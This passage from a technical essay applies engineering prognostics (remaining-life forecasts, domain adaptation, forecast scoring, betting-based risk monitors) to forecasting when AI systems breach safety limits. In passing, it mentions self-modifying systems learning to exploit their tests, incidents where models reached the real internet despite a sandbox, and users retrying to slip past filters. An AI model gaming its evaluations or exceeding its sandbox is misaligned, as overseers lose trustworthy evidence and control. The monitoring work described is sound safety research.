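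The retention limit also needs to match the safety requirement. If the only fact that matters is an instruction never to contact a certain client, a 70% limit is far too low. With q = 0.98, the chance that the agent has lost this instruction passes 5% at the third rewrite.

### The exponential law of disorder

A more ambitious proposal covers whole systems of agents. Liu (2026), in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, defines disorder S as a weighted average of three shortfalls: information lost between agents, errors in tasks, and inconsistency between sessions. Liu proposes that, without outside controls,

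S(t) = S₀ × e^(αt),

where t counts rounds of interaction. For a system of five agents, Liu estimates α at 0.0046 per round, so disorder doubles about every 150 rounds and grows tenfold in 500. If this were right, an operator could measure S early and calculate the breach date.

The law can't hold indefinitely, because S is an average of quantities between 0 and 1, and under the law a system that starts at 0.05 would pass 1 after about 650 rounds. Errors that spread from agent to agent might grow exponentially at first, but their growth would have to slow as fewer correct items remained to corrupt.

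The argument for exponential growth is also incomplete. Liu lists 22 properties of agent systems, such as ambiguous language and imperfect retrieval, and argues that together they make errors accumulate. But errors could accumulate at a constant rate. Exponential growth requires existing errors to produce new ones in proportion to their number, and Liu doesn't establish that they do.

Liu reports over 40,000 trials and an exponential fit with an R² above 0.95, so the curve accounts for more than 95% of the variation. But a straight line fitted to a quantity that grows exponentially until it doubles has an R² of 0.99, so a high R² is weak evidence for either shape. The trials tested message relays, recovery from errors, simultaneous file access and short tasks. Liu doesn't present the measurements over hundreds of rounds that would show the curve. One of the paper's graphs uses an α of 0.040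 for unprotected agents, almost nine times the estimate in the text.

Liu's data on chains of processing steps fit a constant keep-rate much better. The exponential column continues the growth in disorder between two steps and three:

| Steps in the chain | Measured consistency | If each added step keeps 85.5% | If disorder grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | not defined |
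| 2 | 87.4% | 85.5% | 87.4% |
| 3 | 74.1% | 73.1% | 74.1% |
| 5 | 51.8% | 53.4% | below zero |
| 10 | 23.5% | 24.4% | below zero |

These figures are evidence against one of the 22 properties, that passing information along a chain amplifies small errors. They don't directly refute the law, because it concerns rounds of interaction and the figures cover steps in a chain.

The forecast depends heavily on the assumed law of decline. Liu reports that agents' adherence to their operating rules fell from 94% in the first ten sessions to 61% in sessions 180 to 200. Suppose an operator sets the limit at 50%. Counting from session 190, adherence would reach that limit in about 25 sessions if rule-breaking grows exponentially, 62 if adherence falls in a straight line, and 85 if it falls by the same percentage each session. Two readings are not enough to determine which law is right.

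A second paper, *Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework* (Liu, 2026), divides α by a model's capability, so that disorder grows more slowly with better models. Liu then derives how strong the controls must be to reverse the growth. That derivation assumes the exponential law, so it can't support the law. Liu calls the law an engineering principle generalised from observed behaviour, not a physical law.

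A third paper, *ADE-PRF*, conflicts with it. Liu writes that disorder typically grows in steps, with slow, nearly linear growth between sudden jumps. The paper's health score also doesn't use the content of the agents' answers, so it can't show whether they are becoming less accurate.

Nobody outside Liu's company appears to have tested the exponential law. The nearest independent evidence is Mittal's analysis of agents on synthetic tasks, where a constant chance of failure per step usually fit best. Under that model, the share of failed runs rises more slowly with each step instead of growing exponentially. For now, an operator shouldn't base a breach date on the exponential law.

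Liu's practical advice applies whatever the shape of the curve. A rule that exists only in an agent's memory can disappear, so irreversible actions need a safeguard outside that memory, such as a script that blocks file deletion unless there is a verified backup.

### Telling a mechanism from a fitted curve

A law describes a mechanism if its parts correspond to things that happen in the system. The laws proposed for AI systems differ in this respect:

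| Candidate law | Basis | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Time left = free memory / rate of loss | A program uses up a resource that a computer can measure | Mechanism |
| Facts left = q^k | Each rewrite drops a fixed share of the facts | Mechanism, if the losses are independent |
| Facts left = room in the notes / facts so far | New facts displace old ones | Mechanism |
| Chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n | More requests give a rare failure more chances | Mechanism, if requests are independent |
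| Straight-line tail for the most dangerous requests (Jones and colleagues) | Statistics of extreme values | Fitted curve with theoretical support |
| Weibull hazard for agents on long tasks | Match to success rates | Fitted curve |
| Exponential disorder | Match to combined scores | Fitted curve |

An operator can test a proposed cause by changing it. Suppose two copies of an agent have the same sessions, but one rewrites its notes after every session and the other after every second session. If rewriting causes the loss and each rewrite keeps 98% of the facts, the share of original facts remaining falls below the 70% limit after 18 sessions in the first copy and 36 in the second. If the size of the notes is the cause instead, both copies should cross the limit at about the same time, and larger notes should delay the breach. A curve fitted to the number of sessions would not predict the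 gap between the copies or the delay from larger notes.

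## When the usage or the model itself changes

The agent whose notes keep 98% of their facts at each rewrite falls below its 70% limit at the 18th rewrite. That is day 18 at one rewrite a day and day 6 at three. A law of decline gives how much use a system can take before it crosses its limit, so an operator who wants a date also has to forecast usage.

Engineers have the same problem with machines. *Integrating Survival-Based Aging Models with Data-Driven RUL Prognostics* (2026) points out that when damage builds up with load, a forecast in calendar time is only approximate unless the future load is known. Daigle and Sankararaman, in *Advanced Methods for Determining Prediction Uncertainty in Model-Based Prognostics*, handle this by making future load an explicit input. Their method starts from the system's present state, simulates it step by step under one possible sequence of loads until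 it reaches the threshold, and records the time. Repeating this for many possible sequences gives a distribution of failure times.

Sankararaman and Goebel say in *Why is the Remaining Useful Life Prediction Uncertain?* that if future loads and conditions were known exactly, there would be a single true remaining life. The only uncertainty left would come from errors in estimating it.

Many methods rely on the unstated assumption that future conditions will resemble past ones. Extending a straight line through eight weeks of violation rates means assuming that next month's users will resemble last month's. Using a neural network trained on failed engines means assuming that new engines will fly similar routes, and researchers have measured what happens when the routes differ.

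### Engines that fly different routes

*Domain Adaptation via Alignment of Operation Profile for Remaining Useful Lifetime Prediction* (2023) describes the cleanest test, which used 15 simulated jet engines with the same type of fault. Five flew short flights of one to three hours, five flew medium ones, and five flew flights of more than five hours. Take-off puts engines under high stress, and long flights reach higher altitudes and speeds, so wear and sensor readings differ between the groups.

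The researchers trained a neural network on one group and tested it on another. They also tried domain adaptation, which adjusts a predictor to new conditions using unlabelled data, in this case sensor readings from the new group without the failure dates. A common version trains three connected networks. A feature network condenses the sensor readings, a forecasting network predicts remaining life from the result, and a classifier tries to tell which group of engines the readings came from. The feature network learns to minimise

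forecasting error − α × classifier error,

where α sets the balance between the two aims. If the classifier can only guess, the condensed readings no longer reveal the flight conditions, and a relationship learned from one group is more likely to hold for the other.

These are the typical errors (root-mean-square errors, for which lower is better):

| Training group and test group | No adaptation | Best adapted result | Trained on the test group's own failures |
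|---|---|---|---|
| Short flights, then long | 7.34 | 3.90 | 2.17 |
| Short flights, then medium | 4.59 | 3.71 | 3.16 |
| Medium flights, then long | 2.63 | 2.58 | 2.17 |

Moving from short flights to long ones more than tripled the error, and adaptation reversed about two-thirds of that increase. Moving from medium flights to long ones raised the error by only 21%, but adaptation did not reliably reduce it. The results in the last column may be too optimistic, because the paper describes no separate engines for testing.

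A model trained on short flights predicts poorly on long ones because short flights cover a narrower range of conditions. *Remaining Useful Lifetime Prediction via Deep Domain Adaptation* (2019) found a similar pattern in the C-MAPSS engines. With adaptation, a network trained under six operating conditions had an error of 28 cycles on engines that flew under one. A network trained under one condition and adapted to six had an error of 49 cycles, down from 72 without adaptation. But that adapted network had mostly moved its predictions towards the average remaining life, so it had learned little about which engines were close to failure.

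*Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (Wang, Ragab and colleagues, 2025) compared eight adaptation methods on all 12 possible transfers between the four C-MAPSS subsets. The average error fell from 36.41 without adaptation to 21.90 with the best method, CADA. On six transfers in a newer, more realistic set of simulated engines, the average fell from 23.98 to 15.75 with another method, ConsDANN.

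These averages exaggerate the effect of changed operating conditions, because in eight of the 12 C-MAPSS transfers the types of fault changed too. Separating the two cases gives a different picture:

| What changed | No adaptation | CADA | DDC (a simpler method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions only (4 transfers) | 19.4 | 20.2 | 17.8 |
| Types of fault, with or without the conditions (8 transfers) | 44.9 | 22.8 | 25.4 |

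Adaptation helped mainly with unfamiliar faults. When only the conditions changed, little accuracy had been lost, and CADA made the forecasts slightly worse. In one transfer between the newer engines, all eight adaptation methods did worse than no adaptation. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two groups of engines were already similar, or that the methods had matched noise in the new data.

Changed conditions also increase error more for some forecasting methods than for others. Networks trained under one operating condition and tested under six, without adaptation, had an error of 72 in the 2019 experiment and 17 in the 2025 comparison. The teams used different networks and prepared the sensor readings differently. One forecaster's published error is therefore a poor guide to how another would perform after a change in usage.

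For an AI developer, the bigger obstacle is that domain adaptation needs many recorded failures to start from. It also needs data from the new conditions, so it can't help until the change has begun. Wang and colleagues add that current methods assume the new conditions will stay the same, whereas real routes, weather and maintenance schedules keep changing.

### When the mix of uses shifts

An AI service can breach its threshold because people start using it differently. Suppose a model commits a violation in 0.1% of ordinary chats and 5% of long agent sessions. If s is the share of agent sessions, then

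total violation rate = (1 − s) × 0.1% + s × 5%.

When agent sessions make up 5% of use, the total violation rate is 0.35%. If their share, s, grows to 20%, the total rises to 1.08%, having crossed the 1% limit when s reached 18.4%. The model has not changed, and its violation rate in each kind of session is the same as before. A fixed probe set with one agent task in every 20 would still give 0.35%, and reverting to an older version of the model would not necessarily help.

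A trend line through the total works well if the mix changes steadily. If the agent share grows by one percentage point a month, the total rises by 0.049 points a month and a straight line correctly predicts a breach in month 14. If the agent share instead doubles every six months, a line fitted to the first three months predicts a breach in month 20, but the breach comes in month 12.

The remedy is to forecast the shares and the violation rates separately. The operator can count the shares almost exactly and may know about changes in advance, such as the launch of a new agent product. The rates come from audits. Because the future shares are uncertain, the operator can report several scenarios:

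| Scenario for the agent share | Operator's probability | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5% | 30% | None |
| Grows by one point a month | 45% | Month 14 |
| Doubles every six months | 25% | Month 12 |

The chance of a breach is then 25% within a year and 70% within 15 months. Anyone who disagrees with the probabilities can replace them without repeating the audits. Daigle and Sankararaman describe a precedent, a forecast for a vehicle's suspension that used a weighted set of three loads. *Uncertainty-Aware Functional Behavior Prediction and Material-Fatigue Assessment for Circular Factory Redeployment* (2026) proposes a model that uses a used tool's present condition and recent loads to predict how it would behave under a planned sequence of future loads.

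Estimating separate rates requires a different sampling plan. A random sample of 10,000 interactions would contain about 500 agent sessions, giving a 95% interval of roughly 3.1% to 6.9% for their violation rate. The agent share at which the total rate breaches 1% could then be between 13% and 30%. If the share grows by one point a month, the breach could come in 8 to 25 months. Auditing 5,000 agent sessions instead would narrow this range to between 11 and 16 months.

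Conditions can also change within a category. If agent sessions double in length and the hazard per step is constant, their violation rate per session rises from 5% to 9.75%, and the total rate breaches the limit when the agent share is only 9.3%. The operator would need separate categories for short and long sessions, or a rate per step.

This approach can't estimate the violation rate for a previously unseen kind of use, but the operator can calculate how high that rate would have to be to push the total above 1%. If the new use takes 2% of sessions and the rest stay at 0.35%, its violation rate would have to exceed 33%. At a 10% share, the critical rate is 6.9%, and 42 independent, representative sessions without a violation would be enough to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. Limiting the new use to a small share at first therefore helps keep the total within the limit, but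 it doesn't protect the people in those sessions, and it doesn't help if a single failure would be unacceptable.

The models in Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its cybersecurity incidents faced conditions that their developer had not planned for. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the real internet. Pre-release tests had not predicted the incidents. No trend pointed to them either, since a later analysis found that the biased reasoning involved had generally been declining across Anthropic's production models.

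### People who adapt to the safeguards

People who want to misuse a model respond to its safeguards, unlike a bearing, which doesn't respond to its maintenance schedule. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how malicious use of its models has evolved since 2025 and how the company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. When either side changes its methods, it also changes the conditions that a forecast about the other side depends on.

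Simply retrying raises a user's chance of getting a harmful request past a filter. If the filter misses 10% of harmful requests, a person who makes four attempts has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. The violation rate per request stays at 10%, so an operator who tracks only that rate would not see how many persistent users succeed.

Learning from others is harder to forecast. Suppose a new approach gets past the filter half the time, and its share of harmful requests starts at 0.1% and doubles every week. The overall miss rate rises from 10.04% to 10.32% in three weeks, far too little to notice in a weekly audit of 1,000 harmful requests. Even with perfect measurements, extending that rise in a straight line would put the rate at 15% about 50 weeks later, but it would get there in about four.

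The method that Jones and colleagues used for rare failures would not solve this, because it assumes a fixed distribution of requests. An operator could instead estimate how often new approaches have appeared and how quickly the company contained them. That would give a hazard rate for such events, but from only a few cases, and the people causing them would still be adapting.

### Models that change the data they meet

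Deploying a model can also change the data it encounters, an effect called performative shift. A common response to changing data is to retrain the model on recent records. In *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, Kabra and Patel (2024) prove that under performative shift, retraining can produce a worse model even when the model affects the data in a simple way.

Their result is easiest to see with a model that predicts a single number, θ, for everyone. Suppose the outcomes then have an average of 1 + θ/2 and a standard deviation of 1 + θ/2, so a higher prediction both raises the outcomes and spreads them out. Each retraining sets the prediction to the average outcome under the previous version:

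| Version | Prediction | Mean squared error on the data used for training | Mean squared error after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.13 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 3.06 | 3.53 |

Every new version looks better than its predecessor on the old data, then does worse after release because people react to it. The error eventually settles at 4, twice that of the original model. In general,

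extra error = lowest possible error × σ²/(1 − μ)²,

where μ and σ measure how strongly the prediction affects the average outcome and its spread. Both are 0.5 in this example. If the prediction affects only the average, σ is zero and retraining does lead to the best model.

Kabra and Patel show that a penalty on the size of the model's parameters can correct the problem, but choosing its strength requires a good estimate of how the data respond. Their proofs cover simple regression models, so they don't show how large the effect is for chatbots or agents.

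An update to a model could change how people use it. Suppose one makes the model much more useful in long agent sessions, so their share of use grows from 5% to 20%. This shift pushes the total violation rate above the 1% limit. A forecast that assumed these shares don't depend on the model would miss the breach. An agent also changes its own environment whenever it writes notes or files that it will read later.

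### Updates and the expiry of evidence

A provider's changes can alter a model's performance overnight, as the faults in Claude's serving software did. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability expires with such changes. They propose that engineers write a "reliability case" that states what the system is meant to do, under what conditions, what counts as a failure, and what tests and monitoring support the claim of reliability. It would also list the changes that require new evidence, including new models or tools and changes to prompts, policies, skills and workflows.

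The conditions in a reliability case include the intended users and the kinds of input, so a shift in usage can make the evidence out of date even when the system itself has not changed. For example, the tests behind the 0.35% figure would no longer support a claim about the service if agent sessions grew to a fifth of use.

Pan and colleagues would treat each update as a repair and compare the failure rates before and after it. The comparison has to account for changes in the usage mix. Suppose an update reduces the violation rate by a fifth in both kinds of session, to 0.08% in non-agent sessions and 4% in agent sessions, while the agent share grows from 5% to 25%. The overall rate still triples, from 0.35% to 1.06%, because agent sessions make up more of the usage.

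Such comparisons also need a lot of data. If an update raises the violation rate from 0.35% to 0.525%, a company needs about 11,400 audited interactions from each version for the expected difference to be two standard errors. At 1,000 audits a week, that is almost three months of records from each version, and the company may well release another update before then.

Frequent updates also make a gradual trend hard to detect. In the earlier example, the violation rate has a drift of 0.05 points a week and a volatility of 0.1. If an update restarts the record every four weeks, the standard error of the drift estimated from each stretch is 0.1/√4, or 0.05, which is as large as the drift itself.

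The operator may still be able to use data from before an update if the update changed the level of the violation rate but not how fast it rises. In that case, the operator can measure the rise within each stretch, leave out the jumps between stretches, and combine the results. Four stretches of four weeks reduce the standard error to 0.025, the same as for an uninterrupted record of 16 weeks. Combining stretches is reasonable if the drift comes from growing agent use and the updates don't affect that growth, but not if one of the updates replaced the memory system that was causing the drift.

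The forecast must then include the jumps from future updates. Suppose the same rate is now 1.0%, the limit is 2.0% and the drift is known. Without updates, the rate has a 12% chance of being above the limit in week 12. If the company makes three updates by then, and each moves the rate up or down at random with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, the chance rises to 21%. The average forecast is the same in both cases, so an operator who looked only at the average would miss the added risk.

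Expiry is harder to define for an agent with memory, because every session changes what it will read in the next one. If every change counted, no test result would outlast a session. Pan and colleagues say evidence remains valid while conditions are "materially unchanged", which leaves the operator to decide what is material. A reasonable rule would treat the gradual filling of the memory as part of the decline being forecast, and restart the record when someone replaces the model that writes the notes. AgingBench's results support this distinction, since replacing that model sometimes made an agent lose most of its stored facts and sometimes none.

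For systems that modify themselves, Pan and colleagues propose giving every lasting change a version number, testing it independently, and requiring a person to confirm consequential changes. They warn that a higher score after such a change may mean only that the system has learned to exploit the test.

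## Testing a forecast and deciding what to do with it

An operator can compare a forecast with the actual failure date only after the system fails. Until then, the operator has to judge the forecast by other evidence, and may have to act on it in a way that prevents the failure. Prognostics researchers have methods for both situations, and statisticians have developed alarms as an alternative to forecasts.

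### Scoring forecasts against a known failure date

In *Prognostic Performance Metrics*, Goebel, Saxena and colleagues define two measures that suit forecasts of remaining life better than an average error does. One is the prognostic horizon, the time between the first acceptably accurate forecast and the failure. Arias Chao and colleagues used it in their jet-engine tests. Suppose a chatbot breaches its safety threshold in week 40, and the operator accepts errors of up to 10% of its total life, or four weeks. Forecasts of a breach between weeks 36 and 44 then count as accurate. If the forecasts first enter that range in week 28, the horizon is 12 weeks. If they leave the range and return, the cautious choice is to count from the last time they enter it.

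The horizon has to be longer than the time needed to act. If a spare part took 20 cycles to arrive, the hybrid jet-engine model's 37-cycle horizon would be long enough, but the 16-cycle horizon of the network without physics would be too short.

The second measure, α–λ accuracy, is stricter because the permitted error shrinks as failure approaches. It requires

(1 − α) × true RUL ≤ predicted RUL ≤ (1 + α) × true RUL

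at a chosen point λ, which is the fraction of time elapsed between the first forecast and the failure. If the chatbot's first forecast was in week 20, then λ = 0.5 is week 30, when ten weeks remain. With α = 0.2, a forecast of 8 to 12 weeks passes. In week 38 it would have to be between 1.6 and 2.4 weeks.

When a forecast is a distribution, Goebel and colleagues require at least a share β of its probability to fall inside these bounds. In their example, a neural network predicted the remaining life of lithium-ion batteries, and at least half the probability had to fall within 10% of the true value. The forecast met this requirement at six of 11 checks.

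A forecast can fail this test because the system is unpredictable. In the earlier example, a chatbot's violation rate was one percentage point below its limit, with a known drift of 0.05 points a week and a volatility of 0.1. The exact distribution of breach times puts at most about 36% of its probability within 20% of any one value. Even a forecaster who knew that distribution would therefore fail the test with β at 50%, whenever the breach occurred.

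Calibration is a fairer test of such a forecaster. A set of 90% intervals is calibrated if 90% of them contain the true date. A good forecast also needs intervals narrow enough to support a decision, since very wide intervals can be calibrated too. Checking calibration takes many failures. With only five, a forecaster whose "90%" intervals contain the true date just 60% of the time still has about a one-in-three chance of being right in at least four.

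Forecasts for a fixed period are easier to check, because systems that don't fail also provide evidence. If a company gives each of 40 separate deployments a 10% chance of a breach within 12 weeks, about four should breach. Weekly forecasts for a single deployment cover overlapping periods, so 40 of those provide much less evidence.

### Why late forecasts cost more

Researchers who use NASA's simulated turbofan engines often score forecasts with an asymmetric formula. If d is the predicted remaining life minus the true one, the penalty is

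e^(−d/13) − 1 for an early forecast (d < 0), and e^(d/10) − 1 for a late one (d ≥ 0).

A forecast that is 20 cycles early gets a penalty of 3.7, and one that is 20 cycles late gets 6.4. The total is the sum of the penalties for all the engines. Because the penalty grows exponentially, one forecast that is 50 cycles late adds 147, as much as 23 forecasts that are 20 cycles late. A single engine can therefore determine which of two methods looks better.

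A forecast that puts the breach too early leads to unnecessary work, such as retraining a chatbot a month too soon. If the forecast puts it too late, the chatbot breaches its threshold while the operator still expects a month of safe use. Goebel and colleagues point out that beyond some critical delay, a late prediction is equivalent to no prediction.

The numbers 13 and 10 don't measure the harm from any particular failure, and the penalty for lateness should probably be much larger for a serious safety breach. An operator can allow for this by planning around an early percentile of the forecast instead of its average. The chatbot in the drift example has an average of 20 weeks left but a 5% chance of a breach within about nine, so a cautious operator would plan around nine weeks.

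### Testing before anything has failed

Acting on a forecast usually makes it hard to score, because if the operator replaces a part in time, nobody learns when it would have failed. Goebel and colleagues call this the "paradox of prognostics". A developer of AI models can partly avoid the problem by keeping a retired model running on copies of incoming requests, without showing users its answers, to see when its violation rate would have crossed the limit. This works for a chatbot's individual replies, but less well for an agent whose actions would have changed what happened next.

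*Evaluation of Remaining Useful Life Prediction Algorithms in the Absence of Run-to-Failure* (Roychoudhury, Sheth and Wassar, 2026) proposes a way to test forecasts without waiting for a failure. The test treats today's reading as the failure threshold and checks how well past forecasts predicted when the system would reach it. Suppose a chatbot's violation rate was 1.0% in week 20 and was forecast to rise by 0.05 percentage points a week, which would take it to 1.4% in week 28. If it actually reached 1.4% today, in week 30, the forecast was two weeks too early, an error of 20% of the ten weeks the rise took.

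They also ran a simpler check, which asks whether past forecasts predicted today's reading itself. They applied both to four industrial systems with between 202 and 343 measurements each. The table shows the share of past forecasts that passed on one example date for each system, with recent forecasts counting for more. A share of at least 50% earned the label "good":

| System | Predicted the reading to within 20% | Predicted the timing to within 40% |
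|---|---|---|
| Gas filter | 62% | 14% |
| Electrical bushing | 100% | 14% |
| Hot-oil heater | 36% | 0% |
| Gas-separation membrane | 100% | 40% |

All four systems failed the timing test, even with its generous tolerance. For the filter and the heater, the paper describes forecasts that overestimated the remaining life, which is the more dangerous error. The paper's summary scores look much better, but they use only the check on readings. When all forecasts count equally, these scores average 0.76 to 1.00 out of 1 over the last 30% of each record.

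Both results can be true if the trend is slow. Suppose a violation rate rises from 1.00% to 1.15% in ten weeks, and the forecaster expected half that rise. The predicted reading, 1.075%, is only 7% too low. But the forecaster would have expected the rate to take 20 weeks to reach 1.15%, twice the true time. Even a forecast of no change would have passed the check on readings. Roychoudhury and colleagues leave comparing their test with a simple alternative for future work.

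The timing test assumes that degradation moves in one direction, its cause doesn't change, and the measurements are reliable. A violation rate can fall and rise again, so an operator should use the first date it reached today's level. Sampling noise also shifts that date, typically by about two weeks in this example with 10,000 probes.

Passing the test wouldn't show that the trend will continue to the real limit. Roychoudhury and colleagues call their test "necessary but not sufficient" for that reason. They also suggest that their four cases support the assumption that accuracy before the limit indicates accuracy at the limit, but the cases can't support it because none of the systems ran to failure. A prediction model that declines slowly for a year and then breaks down could pass every check until the breakdown.

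### Simple rules that a forecast has to beat

A forecast's good score means little unless it is compared with the scores of other methods. *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods* reports that more than seventy publications have used the simulated engine data, but that their results were hard to compare because of a lack of common benchmarks and misunderstandings about the datasets. A forecast for a deployed AI model should beat at least three simple rules.

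A no-change rule predicts that the safety measure will stay at its current value. This rule is hard to beat over short periods when the measure moves slowly, as with the ADE-PRF health scores. But the rule never predicts a breach, so a forecast of the breach date needs a different baseline, such as the average lifetime or hazard rate of earlier deployments.

A fixed review interval does not depend on the model's condition. If breach times follow the distribution in the drift example, replacing the chatbot every nine weeks prevents about 95% of breaches but uses less than half of the chatbot's average life of 20 weeks. A forecast is worthwhile if it lets the company keep most chatbots longer without raising the risk of a breach above 5%.

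An alarm goes off only after the measured risk has risen, so it doesn't require a model of the future. Its weaknesses are false alarms and delay, which recent statistical work has made easier to calculate.

### Alarms with a limit on false ones

An operator who tests a model every week will eventually get a bad result by chance. Sequential risk monitoring limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator looks. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe it as a series of bets against the claim that the risk is within its limit. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1, and after t audited answers

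wealth = Π(1 + λᵢ(zᵢ − ε)).

Here zᵢ is 1 if answer i is a violation and 0 if it isn't, ε is the limit on the violation rate, and λᵢ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier answers. (This λ is unrelated to the one in α–λ accuracy.) The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/δ.

If the risk is within the limit, no bet has a positive expected profit, so the average wealth can't exceed 1. At most one monitor in 20 can ever reach a wealth of 20, because otherwise the average would be above 1. With δ = 0.05, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the whole deployment. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) proves that, in one class of models, for any monitor with this kind of guarantee, there is a betting monitor that raises the alarm no later.

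The chatbot is allowed to violate its policy on at most 3% of harmful requests. With a λ of 1.03, each violation doubles the monitor's wealth and each safe answer reduces it by 3.1%. At a violation rate of exactly 3%, gains and losses balance on average. If the rate jumps to 6%, the wealth reaches 20 after roughly 250 audited requests. If the rate rises only to 3.3%, reaching 20 takes about 20,000 audited requests, even with the best bet size.

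A gradual breach is therefore slow to detect. Suppose the rate crosses 3% while rising by 0.05 percentage points a week. A monitor that starts with a wealth of 1 at that moment and always makes the best possible bet needs about 13 weeks to detect the breach with 1,000 audits a week, or about six weeks with 10,000.

A real monitor can be slower still, because it may lose wealth while the model is safe and then have to regain it. Timans and colleagues reduce this problem by setting bets from recent answers only and betting nothing when the average of those answers is below the limit. In their experiments on image data, a plain running average raised too many false alarms. The betting monitors stayed within their false-alarm limit but took longer to detect real violations.

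Other versions monitor the average error since deployment. Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced one in 2022 that raises an alarm when the lowest plausible value of this average exceeds the highest plausible value of the original error by more than a set tolerance. If a violation rate stays at 1% for 40 weeks and then jumps to 5%, the average takes another 40 weeks to reach 3%, so it is a poor choice for detecting a breach in the sense used here.

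In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) make this cheaper by having another model label most of the answers and using a few true labels to correct that model's bias. They tested the method on a small language model answering exam-style questions, with one true label and 15 unlabelled questions per step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error crossed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 when the monitor used only the true labels. With GPT-4.1 as the labeller, it came at about step 450. Their default settings allow up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, and lowering that chance would delay the alarm further.

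In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) monitor models that keep adjusting themselves to incoming data, using the model's own uncertainty instead of new labels. Their guarantee depends on how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones after the data change. When Zhang and colleagues tried this method on increasingly noisy images, it raised no alarm during the test. Zhang and colleagues' own method responded about 160 steps after the average error crossed the limit.

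The labelling budget also limits how soon a monitor can respond. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) studies a monitor that can label only a share b of requests while the model is safe. He proves that if the monitor uses only past labels to choose what to label, its worst-case delay includes a wait of about 1/b requests, on top of the time needed to gather evidence. If b is 1%, the wait is about 100 requests. A busy chatbot receives that many in minutes, but an agent with 20 sessions a week would need five weeks to reach 100.

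Changes in the inputs can trigger extra labelling to shorten the wait, but they shouldn't trigger the alarm themselves. Cao tested an income-prediction model trained in California on data from two other places whose inputs differed from California's by similar amounts. The error fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington, DC, but rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Even a harmless change in the inputs can make the monitor request nearly every label.

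An operator can also get advance warning by setting an alarm below the real limit. With 10,000 audits a week and the same steady rise, an alarm at 2.5% would go off about four weeks before the rate reached 3%. It would also go off for a chatbot whose rate levelled out at 2.6%, below the limit. A forecast improves on this alarm if it can distinguish between the two chatbots.

### Judging a forecast by the decisions it leads to

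Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues (2023), in *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance*, score a forecasting method by what its users end up paying. They combine the method with a rule for acting on its forecasts, and calculate

M = (cost per unit of time − cost with perfect foresight) / cost with perfect foresight.

An M of 0 means the decisions were as good as possible, and an M of 10% means they cost 10% more than necessary. Regol and colleagues used the same kind of comparison for their retraining scheduler.

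Kamariotis and colleagues trained four methods on 80 of NASA's simulated engines and tested them on 20 others. The operator could replace an engine every ten cycles, and a failure cost ten times as much as a planned replacement. The simplest rule is to replace the engine when

chance of failure before the next decision × cost of failure ≥ cost of replacement.

With this rule and the best method, a neural network, no engine failed and M was 1.6%. Based on the replacement dates in the paper, a fixed schedule of replacing every engine at 130 cycles, which all 20 would have survived, would have cost 69% more than perfect foresight. The forecasts were therefore very valuable here, although Kamariotis and colleagues warn that 20 engines are too few to estimate M reliably.

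Costs depend on the decision rule as well as the forecast. With a more elaborate rule and the same type of network, M rose to 4.8%, mainly because many engines were replaced ten cycles earlier. Adjusting the probability that triggers action under the simple rule reduced costs further, partly by correcting for methods that overstated the risk. But that adjustment can be dangerous when failures are very expensive. In one case, raising the probability from 0.85 to 0.90 let two of the 80 training engines fail, and M rose sharply.

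The decision is harder when a replacement takes time to arrive. In a second test, a spare took 20 cycles to arrive and the next decision was always ten cycles away, so the operator had to order a spare when the chance of failure within 30 cycles was high enough. Costs rose for all four methods. For one engine, the operator following the rule ordered a spare at cycle 170 and took the engine out of service at cycle 180. The spare arrived at cycle 190, and the ten cycles of downtime cost as much as the replacement.

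The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that needs eight weeks of retraining and recertification and is reviewed every four weeks, so the company needs to estimate the chance of a breach within 12 weeks. Suppose starting too early costs $100,000 and a breach before the new version is ready costs $500,000. The company should then start when that chance reaches 20%. In the earlier example of a violation rate drifting towards its limit, the chance was 27% using eight weeks of data alone and 10% after including data from earlier chatbots. The company would therefore start now if it relied on the first forecast, but wait if it relied on the second.

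### Lead time and rollback time

A company that waits for an alarm remains over its limit for the detection time plus the time it takes to act, unless it switches the service off. The table applies this to the chatbot with a 3% limit, 10,000 audits a week and the monitor described above:

| Change in the violation rate | Response | Time over the limit | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps to 6% | Rollback in ten minutes | About 4 hours | 6% |
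| Jumps to 6% | Retraining and recertification in eight weeks | About 8 weeks | 6% |
| Rises by 0.05 points a week | Rollback in ten minutes | About 6 weeks | 3.3% |
| Rises by 0.05 points a week | Retraining and recertification in eight weeks | About 14 weeks | 3.7% |

A trend forecast can't help with either jump. If the only remedy for a jump takes eight weeks, the company needs a fallback ready in advance, such as an older model or a restricted version of the service.

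When the rise is gradual and rollback is quick, a forecast could prevent up to six weeks over the limit, but an alarm set slightly below the limit would do much the same. The forecast is most useful in the last row, where it has to identify the breach at least eight weeks ahead. An alarm would have to be set at about 2.3% to give that much warning, and the company would then pay to recertify chatbots whose rate was going to level out at 2.5%.

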